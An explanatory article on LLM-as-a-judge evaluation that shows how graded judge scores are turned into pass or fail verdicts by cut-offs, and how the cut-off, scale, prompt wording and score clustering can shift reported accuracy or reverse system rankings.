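# Turning graded judge scores into correct or incorrect verdicts: how cut-offs work and when they can be trusted

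## From a judge's score to a verdict: the terms and the practice

An LLM judge is a language model that grades another language model's answers. Researchers use LLM judges to score benchmarks with thousands of questions, and companies use them to test products before release, because reading every answer by hand takes too long. The judge often returns a score, for instance from 0 to 100. A fixed rule then turns each score into "correct" or "incorrect", and the share of answers marked correct becomes the model's reported accuracy. That accuracy depends on the cut-off between the two verdicts, which people often simply copy from an earlier paper or type into a settings file.

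### One question, graded, cut and counted

A graded score, written s, is a number that a judge gives on a scale with more than two values. For example, the judge prompt in *Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) includes the question "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" as one of its examples. The reference answer, which is the known right answer that the judge receives for comparison, is "York". Suppose four models reply "York", "She was born in the city of York", "Yorkshire" and "London", and a judge gives them 100, 95, 60 and 0. The 0 for "London" comes from the prompt, and the other three scores are hypothetical.

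To turn scores into an accuracy figure, someone has to choose a cut-off, written τ. An answer that scores τ or higher gets the verdict "correct", and an answer that scores lower gets "incorrect". The pass rate is the share of answers that get the verdict "correct". With τ = 70, the first two replies pass and the pass rate is 50%. With τ = 50, "Yorkshire" also passes, so the same replies and grades give a pass rate of 75%.

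If the expected answer is York, the reply "Yorkshire" isn't false, since York is in Yorkshire, but a quiz host would probably want something more specific. Whoever sets the cut-off τ decides whether the reply counts as correct, usually without having seen it.

Still, the question is an objective task, meaning its answers are right or wrong whatever the grader's taste. Examples of such tasks include arithmetic, factual questions and code that must pass tests. A wrong verdict on an objective task is either a false accept, where a wrong answer passes, or a false reject, where a right answer fails.

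Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. The share of answers that are correct, here 60%, is the base rate, written π. A judge with some cut-off passes 54 of the 60 correct answers and 8 of the 40 incorrect ones. Its sensitivity, written q1, is the share of correct answers it passes, here 54/60, or 90%. Its specificity, written q0, is the share of incorrect answers it fails, here 32/40, or 80%. The pass rate is 62%, only two points above the base rate even though 14 of the 100 verdicts are wrong, because the 6 false rejects and 8 false accepts nearly cancel out.

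Sensitivity (q1) and specificity (q0) depend on both the judge and the cut-off, τ. Raising τ can turn passes into fails but not fails into passes, so sensitivity cannot rise and specificity cannot fall.

### Why a model does the marking

Braintrust, a company whose platform tests AI applications, describes LLM judges as "best for subjective judgments like tone, helpfulness, or creativity". A judge can also be useful for factual questions, such as where someone was born, because a correct answer can be worded in many ways. Under exact match, which *FUSE* (2026) contrasts with softer criteria, an answer counts only if it is identical to the reference, so "She was born in the city of York" fails if the reference is "York".

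A common fix is to count shared words. ROUGE-L, the usual measure, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. It divides the length of that sequence by the length of each text and takes the harmonic mean of the two fractions. *Rethinking Communication Metrics* (2026) gives an example with the reference "The weather is cold today" and the candidate "It is freezing today". They share "is" and "today", which make up 2/4 of the candidate and 2/5 of the reference, so the score is about 0.44. The candidate "The weather is hot today" contradicts the reference but shares four of its five words and scores 0.8, so any cut-off that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the contradiction.

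These false rejects also occur in real data. Lin and colleagues found that ROUGE-L missed the correct reply "GCC" when the reference answer was "the Gulf Cooperation Council". It also missed "They were mean to the other animals" as a correct reply to a question about whether some characters were nice to the other critters, where the reference answer was "no". Their judge, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, passed both replies. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), 37.5% of the correct answers had a ROUGE-L score below 20 out of 100, so a cut-off of 30 on those answers would have a sensitivity of 62.5% at best. The researchers switched to an LLM judge and gave it the question, the reference answer and the reply.

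A judge's score can itself be wrong. Lin and colleagues describe a question about when it became law to stand for the national anthem, with the reference answer "6/22/1942". GPT-3.5 answered that no federal law requires standing and, when used to judge that answer, scored it 100. They believe the model relied on its own knowledge and largely ignored the reference. Measured against the reference, this is a false accept, and no cut-off would have prevented it because the score was 100.

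Even when the goal is a yes or a no, a judge can be asked for a number to allow for answers that are mostly right. CVS Health's *Continuous Judge*, a documentation page for a software package described further below, gives this reason. Lin and colleagues have an example, though they use it for another purpose. The question was when the last bear was killed in the UK, and the reference answer was "c. 1000 AD". The reply put it over a thousand years ago, in the ninth century, and added that no specific date was available. The judge passed it, and Lin and colleagues agreed. A stricter marker could object that the ninth century ended about a hundred years too early, so a middling grade seems more accurate than a pass or a fail.

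Many analyses, including accuracy, need two-valued labels, so graded scores must first be converted to correct or incorrect. Lin and colleagues used AUROC to test whether measures of a model's uncertainty predict which of its answers are wrong. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. As they point out, it works only on two-valued labels, so they used a cut-off to convert the scores.

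### Where the 70 comes from

Lin and colleagues state their rule as "Responses with scores above 0.7 are deemed correct." They prompt the judge to rate the "level of consistency" between answer and reference from 0 to 100, so 0.7 corresponds to 70. They give no reason for this value where they state the rule or where they set out the prompts. Each prompt contains two graded examples, one at 100 and one at 0, but no description of an answer worth 70.

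They compared the judge's verdicts with human ones on three question-answering datasets, using 33 answers from each of three models per dataset. Agreement was 98.0% on TriviaQA (trivia questions), 95.9% on Natural Questions (a harder set of factual questions) and 90.9% on CoQA (questions about a passage of text). This is decent evidence that the rule worked for GPT-3.5 on those datasets, although with only 99 answers per dataset, the 90.9% is uncertain by about six points either way. The check covered only one cut-off, so it doesn't show that 70 works better than 50 or 90. The agreement figures also don't separate false accepts from false rejects.

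Later papers reused the prompt and the cut-off. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, added an example to the prompt and put tags around the rating so that a program could find it. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, added an instruction against extra commentary. Explicitly following Lin and colleagues, they kept the rule that an answer is correct if its rating exceeds 70 out of 100. SENECA is a method for estimating entropy, a measure of how spread out a set of outcomes is, from small samples. One of its uses is to flag wrong answers by how much a model's replies vary when it answers the same question repeatedly. Testing that use requires verdicts on which answers are correct.

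The hand check that Lin and colleagues did on three datasets in 2023 covers neither the judge nor any of the data to which McCabe and Huang applied the cut-off of 70. Their judge was Granite-4.0-H-Small, an IBM model with 32 billion parameters, which graded the answers of five models, including its own. Their six datasets ranged from biomedical questions to mathematics word problems. Where a question had several reference answers, they kept the highest rating, which can raise a score but never lower it.

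This does not necessarily undermine what *SENECA* set out to show. McCabe and Huang repeated the experiment with a judge that answers only yes or no, and saw no qualitative difference in how the uncertainty methods compared. However, the repeat does not establish what share of the answers was right, which is the figure most people want from a judge.

Cut-offs on text overlap have a similar history. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was above 0.3. The paper introduced this value without giving a reason, though it also tried exact match and another overlap score and found its method robust to the choice. The 0.3 cut-off became common, and *Semantic Density* (2024), for example, starts from it. *Word-Sequence Entropy* (2024), on medical questions, passes an answer if either ROUGE-L or a separate measure of sentence similarity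 exceeds 0.5. The "freezing" paraphrase, which scored 0.44 on ROUGE-L, is correct under the first rule but passes the second only if its sentence similarity is above 0.5.

The 0.3 cut-off applies to the amount of shared wording, and the 0.7 cut-off to a model's rating of consistency. There is no fixed way to convert between the two scales, so the higher number doesn't imply a stricter standard.

### Pass marks in evaluation tools

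Outside research papers, users often enter the cut-off in a form. Braintrust takes a value between 0 and 1 and shows scores at or above it in green and the rest in red. Lin and colleagues pass only answers that score above 0.7, so a user who enters 0.7 in Braintrust changes their rule slightly, because a score of exactly 0.7 now passes. On their scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, the original rule passes scores of 71 or more (τ = 71). The difference is trivial unless the judge gives many scores of 70.

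Braintrust also advises users choosing a judge model to compare candidates on representative examples that people have scored, including ambiguous and failing cases. The same examples could help them set the pass mark.

Promptfoo, another testing tool, has more complicated rules, which its developers describe in *Model-graded metrics*. If the user sets a pass mark, the score must reach it, and an explicit "fail" from the judge still overrides a high score. If the user doesn't set one, the judge's explicit verdict decides. If the judge gives no verdict either, any score above zero passes, so a partly correct answer that earns a tenth of the credit is a pass. The developers list this among the common problems and suggest either setting a pass mark of 1 or instructing the judge to state the verdict itself. Four of the built-in metrics, such as the one for relevance to the question, have a default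 pass mark of 0.5. The sample settings on the same page, which are easy to copy but only illustrate how to write a setting, use 0.7, 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 1.

The choice of scale matters as much as the cut-off. UQLM, a Python package from the American healthcare company CVS Health, scores answers for signs of hallucination (false or misleading content). Its judges see the question and the answer being scored, but no reference answer. *UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) offers four templates for the judge's reply, and a user can give each judge on a panel a different one. The table compares the templates and applies to each two familiar cut-offs that are not part of the templates themselves.

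| Template | Scores the judge can give | Passes at τ = 0.5 | Passes at τ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0 incorrect, 1 correct | correct | correct |
| Ternary | 0 incorrect, 0.5 uncertain, 1 correct | uncertain or correct | correct |
| Five-point | 0 completely incorrect, 0.25 mostly incorrect, 0.5 partially correct, 0.75 mostly correct, 1 completely correct | partially correct or better | mostly correct or better |
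| Continuous | any value from 0 to 1 | 0.5 or more | 0.7 or more |

A cut-off of 0.5 turns every "uncertain" into a "correct" on the ternary scale, which CVS Health's *Ternary Judge (True/False/Uncertain)* describes as the default. On the binary scale the cut-off hardly matters, because the judge has already made what CVS Health's *Binary Judge (True/False)* calls "a definitive decision". The five-point scale has only a few possible scores, so every τ above 0.5 and up to 0.75 gives the same verdicts.

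The two templates also score the same wording differently. In CVS Health's *Likert Scale Judge*, which documents the five-point template, "mostly correct" becomes 0.75, while the page on the continuous template gives 0.7 as its example of a mostly correct response. Under the inherited rule, which passes only scores above 0.7, a mostly correct response would pass with 0.75 on the five-point scale but fail with 0.7 on the continuous one.

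With a panel of judges, the user must also choose how to combine their scores. UQLM can report the average, the median or the minimum. If three judges give an answer 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the answer passes a cut-off of 0.7 on the average (0.73) and the median (0.8) but fails on the minimum (0.5).

A user of any of these tools could defend a cut-off of 0.5 as the midpoint, 0.7 as the value others have used, or 1 as the cautious choice. None of these reasons is based on the judge's actual errors or the answers it has to grade, so they don't show which cut-off is right.

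## What the judge's number measures when the task has a right answer

A score of 70 could mean that 70% of an answer is right, that the answer is fairly close to the reference, or that the judge estimates a 70% chance that it is correct. A cut-off of 70 would therefore accept some partly wrong answers in the first case, some near misses in the second, and some answers with up to an estimated 30% chance of being wrong in the third.

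### One wrong answer, several scores

Suppose a model is asked how many pencils a school has left if it starts with 17 boxes of 24 and gives away 8 pencils. The reference answer is 400, because 17 × 24 = 408 and 408 − 8 = 400. The model replies "17 × 24 = 398, and 398 − 8 = 390". Its method is sound, but a multiplication error makes its final answer wrong.

One judge might measure how much of the answer is right. It could give one mark each for choosing to multiply, getting the product, choosing to subtract, subtracting correctly from the product the reply got, and reaching the right total. The reply would earn three of the five marks, or 60 out of 100. Another judge might measure how close the reply's total is to the reference total. Since 390 is 2.5% below 400, this judge could give 97.5.

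A third judge might report its confidence that the reply is correct, which should be near 0 if it thinks the reply is wrong. But if it is told only to report its "confidence", it may give its confidence in its own verdict instead, so a near-certain "incorrect" would get a 99.

The reply gives the wrong number of pencils. With a cut-off of τ = 70, it fails on marks but passes on closeness. With τ = 50, it passes on both.

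The 60 is a count of marks and the 97.5 is a distance, so neither is the probability that the reply is correct. The judge's confidence is a probability only if it matches how often answers are correct, so that, for example, 20% of the answers that score 20 are correct. Checking this requires answers already labelled as correct or incorrect.

Existing prompts ask judges for different quantities. Lin and colleagues asked for consistency with the reference, which is a kind of closeness. In UQLM, "uncertain" on the ternary template and "partially correct" on the five-point template both count as 0.5, so a panel that mixes the templates can average one judge's "uncertain" with another's "partially correct".

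### The distribution behind a score

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. When the judge is about to write the score, it therefore has a probability for each possible score. Suppose it gives 60% to "5" and 40% to "1". The software can take the most likely score (the mode), which is 5, draw a score at random according to the probabilities, or average the scores weighted by their probabilities, which gives 3.4. With a cut-off of τ = 4, the answer passes on the mode, passes 60% of the time on a random draw, and fails on the average.

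Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *TrustJudge* that taking the mode discards information. Their proof compares two distributions over the same two scores, such as 5 and 1, that put different probabilities on 5, both above one half. The mode is 5 for both, but the average is 4.6 when 5 has 90% of the probability and 3.4 when it has 60%.

The proof is correct, but it shows only that the average separates some cases that the mode can't. The average loses information too. A judge that puts all its probability on 3 and a judge that splits it evenly between 1 and 5 both average 3, although the first rates the answer half right and the second gives it even odds of being right or wrong.

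In their experiments, the judge scores each answer out of 100, and the software averages over the probabilities and converts the result back to the five-point scale. They measured how often a judge's scores for two answers conflicted with its choice when it compared the two directly. Over 10,800 pairs, the conflict rate for Llama-3.1-70B fell from 23.3% with ordinary five-point scores to 14.9% with this method. In a smaller test with three other judges, the rate fell from 25.3% to 21.8% on coding questions but did not improve on maths questions (19.4% before and 19.6% after). These tests measure only consistency, so a judge that prefers the wrong answer both times still passes.

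Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested judges' accuracy on pairs of answers in which one was known to be preferred. Using the average of a judge's score distribution was more accurate than using its mode in 92 of 120 comparisons across four judges. Some of the largest gains were on reasoning questions, where each judge scored the two answers separately from 1 to 9. Without written reasoning, switching from the mode to the average raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 80.3% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 64.8% to 81.9%.

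Most of the advantage of averaging came from breaking ties. Across the whole benchmark, the mode gave both answers the same score in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama, and each tie earned half a point. On the other pairs, the two methods were about equally accurate. A verdict on a single answer has no tie to break, so these gains don't show that averaging makes pass-or-fail verdicts more accurate.

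Averaging can change those verdicts, though. In one of the paper's examples, two short stories both have a mode of 5, but their averages are 3.84 and 3.31. With τ = 4, both pass on the mode and fail on the average. Switching between the mode and the average while keeping the same τ therefore in effect changes the standard.

Asking the judge to write an explanation before scoring also narrows its distribution of scores. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the typical standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution was 0.039 with an explanation and 0.103 without one. Wang, Zhang and Choi think this happens because the model commits to one line of reasoning, which then determines the score. If so, a distribution with nearly all its probability on one score may reflect only how well that score fits the explanation. For Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the explanation raised the accuracy of the distribution's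 average from 72.7% to 79.3%. The effect on GPT-4o's accuracy was much smaller, and all four judges are older models that were not trained to reason at length.

### How the prompt moves the boundary between scores

The graded response model, which comes from the statistics of exams and questionnaires, describes how a prompt can change a score when the answer stays the same. It assumes that each answer has an underlying quality, θ, on a continuous scale. A rating tends to reach category k once θ passes a boundary, β. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, applied the model to LLM judges and gave each version of the prompt, p, its own boundaries:

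P(s ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−αₚ(θ − βₚₖ)))

An answer at the boundary has a 50% chance of scoring k or more. The parameter α sets how quickly that chance rises as quality improves. Since an answer passes when s ≥ τ, setting k = τ gives the probability that it passes.

Suppose α = 2 and an answer has a quality of 0.8. If one prompt puts the boundary for a score of 4 at 0.5, the answer has a 65% chance of passing with τ = 4. If a reworded prompt moves the boundary to 1.0, the same answer has only a 40% chance of passing with the same cut-off.

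Choi and colleagues estimate θ, which they call "genuine quality", for each judge from that judge's own scores. θ therefore captures whatever those scores have in common across prompts, which need not be correctness. A judge that consistently rewarded long answers would also produce a stable θ.

The study tested seven judges with an original prompt and three lightly edited versions, which had typos, extra line breaks or a few synonyms. The first requirement concerns how tightly answers with the same score cluster in quality, a measure that should vary by no more than 10% between versions of the prompt. The second is that differences between answers should account for at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality, with uncertainty in the estimates accounting for the rest.

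No judge met both requirements on every criterion. Most criteria were matters of taste, such as how engaging a dialogue is. The correctness of replies in the HelpSteer-2 dataset was the closest to an objective task. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash met both requirements there, with 10% on the first and 72% on the second. GPT-4o missed the first by one percentage point, which means little because the 10% limit is a convention. The two Llama 4 models fell well short on the second, at 54%.

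Judges also used the correctness scale differently from people. The gap in estimated quality between the top-scored and bottom-scored replies was about 1.5 to 1.8 times as wide for the judges as for human raters. So a pass mark that works for human scores may not work for a judge's.

More detailed instructions can make a judge more consistent. In their conference slides, Choi and colleagues report that a detailed rubric for rating dialogues reduced GPT-4o's variation between prompt versions from 23% to 12%, but GPT-4o-mini's only from 16% to 15%.

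### Changing the scale

If changing the scale changed only the units, an item scored 3.5 out of 5 would score 70 out of 100. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. They had six models score 5,497 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100, allowing fractions on every scale, and converted all the scores to a 0-to-1 scale. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores are identical and falls if one set is consistently higher than the other.

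The average agreement between a judge's scores on the three scales was 0.949 on ToxiGen, where the task is to rate how toxic a statement is, and 0.740 on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. The gap was much wider for Mistral-7B, whose agreement was 0.972 on ToxiGen and 0.479 on MT-Bench.

They also compared the models' average scores with those of twelve graduate students on 25 items from each benchmark. The table shows how closely the models and students agreed on each scale, and how the researchers classified the tasks.

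| Benchmark | What the score rates | Type | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS-B | similarity of two sentences | objective-like | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
| ToxiGen | toxicity | objective-like | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| MoralChoice | moral judgments | mixed | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | mixed | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| MT-Bench | open-ended answers | subjective | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |
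| SummEval | summaries | subjective | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |

Li and colleagues recommend the 0–5 scale, which had the highest agreement over all 150 items (0.853, compared with 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10). The evidence for it on objective tasks is weak, because agreement on STS-B was highest with the 0–100 scale, and with only 25 items per benchmark, small differences could easily be chance.

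"Objective-like" here also doesn't mean that there is a right answer to check. The benchmark that comes closest is TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, where agreement was at most 0.565. Li and colleagues point out that its answers are hard to score without more context or reference information. If that explains the low agreement, giving the judge a reference answer would probably help more than changing the scale.

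### Changing the instructions

Rewording a judge's instructions can change its decision even when the meaning stays the same. In *JudgeSense* (2026), Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang tested 25 judges on 880 items, each with two equivalent instructions, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" They also repeated each instruction unchanged, because a judge's answers to the same instruction can vary. DeepSeek V4 Flash gave a summary the same coherence score on only about two-thirds of repeats, even at the setting meant to remove randomness. To isolate the effect of wording, the researchers subtracted the agreement rate on repeats from the agreement rate across wordings.

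Rewording lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points on yes-or-no questions about facts and by 18.1 points on coherence, which judges rated from 1 to 5. Both figures are averages over the judges that gave the same answer on at least 90% of repeats.

The researchers then turned the coherence scores into two labels, with 4 and 5 as "high" and the rest as "low", as a cut-off of τ = 4 would. The judges were no steadier, but the loss shrank to 7.4 points because changes that didn't cross the cut-off, such as from 5 to 4 or from 3 to 2, no longer counted. Someone who kept only the labels would miss more than half of the instability, and could run into it after raising τ to 5. Bellibatlu and colleagues note that a different cut-off would have removed a different share.

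Coherence is a matter of taste, so the 18.1 points may not apply to arithmetic or trivia. The factual questions are a better guide for those tasks, and on them a changed decision means the verdict switched between correct and incorrect. Llama 3 8B gave the same verdict on 99.8% of repeats but on only 88.4% of items after rewording. Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same verdict on 99.2% of repeats and was much steadier after rewording, at 97.6%.

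Instructions that change the grading standard can affect scores far more. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, used language models to mark code from 570 students for a 35-point computer vision exam. Two people had already marked every submission, and their totals differed by 2.61 points on average. The neutral prompt described the judge as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The strict prompt described it as harsh and included instructions to award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and to "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

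Under the strict prompt, the marks from 14 of 17 open-weight models (which anyone can download) differed from the mean of the two human marks by at least 8 points on average. Three of them gave almost every student zero. Large commercial models did better, though GPT-5.5's average error still rose from 2.43 to 4.43 points.

The researchers also read the explanations from two of the strict runs. Among submissions that received a zero, 20% in one run and 43% in the other had explanations that itemised partial credit, so the score did not match the judge's own account of the answer.

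On a second exam, in machine learning, the same strict prompt made ten of the models less accurate and seven more accurate. With the neutral prompt, 15 of the 17 had marked too generously, and the strict prompt offset this for some of them. Lenient instructions helped GPT-5.4 on the vision exam, where it had been marking too low, by cutting its average error from 4.69 to 2.69 points. On the machine learning exam, they raised its average error from 4.30 to 8.30 points.

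The instructions may have reduced the judge's average error only by moving all its scores up or down, so a smaller error doesn't show that the judge has become better at telling good work from bad. Moving the cut-off could change the verdicts in the same way. But when a judge gives every student zero, no cut-off can separate those who did well from those who didn't.

### Generous marks in mathematics

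Judges can also be too generous with particular mistakes. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school exam answers to 14 maths problems. They gave four judges the reference solution and a step-by-step mark scheme, and told them to identify the correct and incorrect reasoning before scoring. Even so, the share of scores off by two points or more ranged from 26% for Qwen 3.5 Plus to 49% for DeepSeek-V3.2. A second human marker, who checked 50 of the answers, was never off by that much.

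The researchers examined 64 answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26 of them, the disagreement was over how serious an error was, and after a calculation mistake the judge often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, the judge was too lenient about gaps in the logic. The remaining 18 involved skipped steps or unusual formatting. A judge that gives credit for missing reasoning might score the pencil answer 80 when the mark scheme allows only 60, which would turn a fail into a pass at τ = 70.

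When Gemini was told to verify the work before scoring it, the share of scores that were off by two points or more rose from 28.7% to 34.8%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for judges that grade other models. On 224 solutions that language models wrote to the same problems, Gemini was off by two points or more only 12.8% of the time, but DeepSeek was still off by that much 43.4% of the time. The marks also cover the whole solution, so a judge can be off by two points and still be right about whether the final answer is correct.

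High scores in mathematics don't always mean the judge is lenient. For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Jadhav, Danve and Shaw wrote correct answers to 60 questions, including 20 in maths. They rewrote each answer with grammar errors, in slang, and in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. Two judges, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, scored the answers from 1 to 10, with instructions to ignore style. Both gave near-perfect scores to most of the maths answers, and the correlation with human scores was about zero.

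That correlation is weak evidence against the judges, because it mostly reflects how little their scores vary. Every maths answer was meant to be correct, so a good judge should give high scores. And with no wrong answers in the set, the experiment can't show how often these judges would pass one.

It does offer some evidence on false rejects. Style had little effect on maths scores, whereas slang lowered essay scores by an average of 1.90 points with Llama. The only statistically significant effect in maths was an average loss of 0.40 points for non-native phrasing with Qwen. Since the scores were whole numbers, at least some correct answers must have lost a full point or more. If an answer dropped from 10 to 9, it would still pass with τ = 7, but with τ = 10 it would fail because of its phrasing.

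## How the cut-off sets the pass rate and can reverse a ranking

As the cut-off rises, a judge passes fewer correct answers and fewer incorrect ones, but the two numbers usually fall at different speeds.

To get a formula, start with the correct answers, which make up a share π of the total. The judge passes a share q1(τ) of them, which adds π·q1(τ) to the pass rate. The other 1 − π of the answers are incorrect. The judge fails a share q0(τ) of those and passes the rest, which adds (1 − π)·(1 − q0(τ)). Together:

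p(τ) = π·q1(τ) + (1 − π)·(1 − q0(τ))

For the earlier example of 100 answers, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62, which matches the 62% found by counting. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) derives an equivalent formula and mentions the extreme case of a judge that passes everything. Such a judge has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its pass rate is 100% however many answers are correct.

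### A thousand answers and four cut-offs

The following example is invented. A judge scores 1,000 answers from 1 to 5, and 600 of them are correct.

| Score | Correct answers | Incorrect answers | All answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 160 | 172 |
| 2 | 24 | 100 | 124 |
| 3 | 84 | 80 | 164 |
| 4 | 180 | 44 | 224 |
| 5 | 300 | 16 | 316 |

This judge is fairly good. It gives a 5 to half of the correct answers and to only 4% of the incorrect ones. But the pass rate depends heavily on the cut-off.

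| Cut-off | Sensitivity | Specificity | False accepts | False rejects | Verdicts that are right | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ = 2 | 98% | 40% | 240 | 12 | 74.8% | 82.8% |
| τ = 3 | 94% | 65% | 140 | 36 | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| τ = 4 | 80% | 85% | 60 | 120 | 82.0% | 54.0% |
| τ = 5 | 50% | 96% | 16 | 300 | 68.4% | 31.6% |

The true figure is 60%, and no cut-off on this scale produces it.

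The cut-offs of 3 and 4 give almost the same number of right verdicts (824 and 820), yet their pass rates are 16.4 points apart. The reason is that the two figures combine the errors differently. The number of wrong verdicts is the sum of false accepts and false rejects, which is 176 at τ = 3 and 180 at τ = 4. The pass rate depends on the difference between them, because each false accept adds a pass and each false reject removes one:

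p(τ) − π = (false accepts − false rejects) / all answers

At τ = 3, the difference is 140 − 36 = 104, so the pass rate is 10.4 points too high. At τ = 4, it is 60 − 120 = −60, so the pass rate is 6 points too low. Someone who compared the cut-offs only by how often the verdicts matched human labels would see no reason to prefer either.

Errors can also cancel out completely. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (2020), a paper on estimating how many items belong to a class, gives an example in which a classifier makes mistakes but still gets the number of positive cases exactly right. A pass rate that matches the true accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

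For a given sensitivity (q1) and specificity (q0), the errors balance at only one base rate, (1 − q0) / (2 − q0 − q1). *Continuous Sweep for Binary Quantification Learning* (2023) gives this formula for classifiers in general. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, so its pass rate is right only if 75% of the answers are correct. The pass rate is too high if fewer are correct and too low if more are. For the invented judge, the balance point is about 85% at τ = 3 and 43% at τ = 4. The true rate of 60% lies between them, so the pass rate is too high at τ = 3 and too low at τ = 4.

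*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) also points out that a judge that accepts most answers can look accurate when most answers are correct, even if it is bad at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. If 900 of 1,000 answers were correct, a judge that passed everything would be right 90% of the time.

### Where scores crowd together

When the cut-off rises, the pass rate falls by the share of answers that no longer qualify. In the example, raising τ from 4 to 5 fails the 224 answers that scored 4, which lowers the pass rate by 22.4 points. Raising τ from 2 to 3 lowers it by only 12.4 points because fewer answers scored 2.

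Even on a 0-to-100 scale, a small change in τ can shift the pass rate substantially if many answers share the same score. If 200 of 1,000 answers score exactly 70, the pass rate is 20 percentage points higher when the rule is "at least 70" than when it is "above 70".

Judges' scores often cluster in a narrow range. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) had four models score solutions to research-level maths problems from 1 to 10, without a reference answer. The two Qwen judges gave scores mostly near 10, although the researchers had selected five incorrect and four correct solutions from other models for each problem. The two GPT-OSS judges used much more of the scale. For the Qwen judges, raising the cut-off from 5 to 6 would probably change the pass rate little, but raising it from 9 to 10 could change it a lot.

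*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found similar crowding in pairs of responses where one was known to be preferred. On a five-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred response higher in 50.1% of pairs and higher or equal in 92.6%, so it gave equal scores in 42.5%. InternLM2.5 20B gave equal scores in 69.0% of pairs. Two responses with equal scores get the same verdict at any cut-off, and moving the cut-off past a common score changes the verdict on every response with that score.

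Crowding near the cut-off also turns small differences between graders into large differences in pass rate. In *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, Lyu and Thompson (2026) compared 33 judge configurations (each a model with a particular prompt and settings) with workers who had rated AI answers to tasks from their own line of work. On the 1-to-9 scale, 7 meant an answer was just good enough to use without edits. One configuration of GPT-OSS-120B came closest to the workers' average score, only 0.12 points above it. But with τ = 7, it accepted 78.4% of the answers, while the workers accepted 61.1%, because its scores were less spread out than theirs and bunched near the cut-off.

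One worker judged the usefulness of each answer, so the 61.1% isn't a true accuracy like the share of sums answered correctly. But on objective tasks too, a judge's average score can be nearly right while its pass rate is far off.

### How two systems change places

A badly placed cut-off may not affect every system equally, so the better system may not come out ahead. In another invented example, a judge scores 100 answers from each of two systems.

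| | Score 5 | Score 4 | Score 3 | Score 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 40 | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| System B | 25 | 40 | 5 | 30 |

With τ = 5, A leads by 40% to 25%. With τ = 4, B's many fours also count as correct, and B leads by 65% to 50%. With τ = 3, A's threes count too, and A leads again by 80% to 70%.

The scores alone don't show which system is better. If only the answers scored four or five are correct, B has 65 correct answers and A has 50. If the answers scored three are also correct, A has 80 and B has 70. The averages don't show this either. If all the scores in the last column are twos, A averages 3.70 and B averages 3.60, even though A may have fewer correct answers.

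Two systems keep the same order at every cut-off only if one system's share of answers at or above each score is never below the other's. Statisticians call this first-order stochastic dominance. It is easy to check with the graded scores, by computing both pass rates at every possible τ and seeing whether the order ever reverses. The check needs no human labels. It shows whether the ranking depends on the choice of cut-off, but not whether the leading system is really better, since the judge may favour that system unfairly.

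School tests have the same problem. In the United States, researchers have found that moving the pass mark can change the size, and even the direction, of trends and gaps in the share of "proficient" pupils.

The pass-rate formula helps explain when a reversal can happen. Suppose the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity for both systems. Subtracting one pass rate from the other gives:

p_A − p_B = (π_A − π_B) · (q1 + q0 − 1)

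The last factor, q1 + q0 − 1, is Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that passes correct and incorrect answers equally often. For the judge in the thousand-answer example, J is 0.59 at τ = 3, 0.65 at τ = 4 and 0.46 at τ = 5. If one system's true accuracy were 10 points higher than another's, its lead in pass rate would shrink to 5.9, 6.5 or 4.6 points at these cut-offs, but would not reverse.

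So if a reversal isn't due to chance, the judge must be scoring the two systems' correct answers differently, or their incorrect answers differently. Perhaps B leaves out its working, and the judge takes off a point even when the result is right. Or perhaps A's wrong answers contain a lot of sound reasoning and earn a three for partial credit. Either way, changing τ affects one system more than the other. With 100 answers per system, a 10-point lead such as A's at τ = 3 could easily be due to chance, though the 15-point leads at the other two cut-offs are harder to explain that way.

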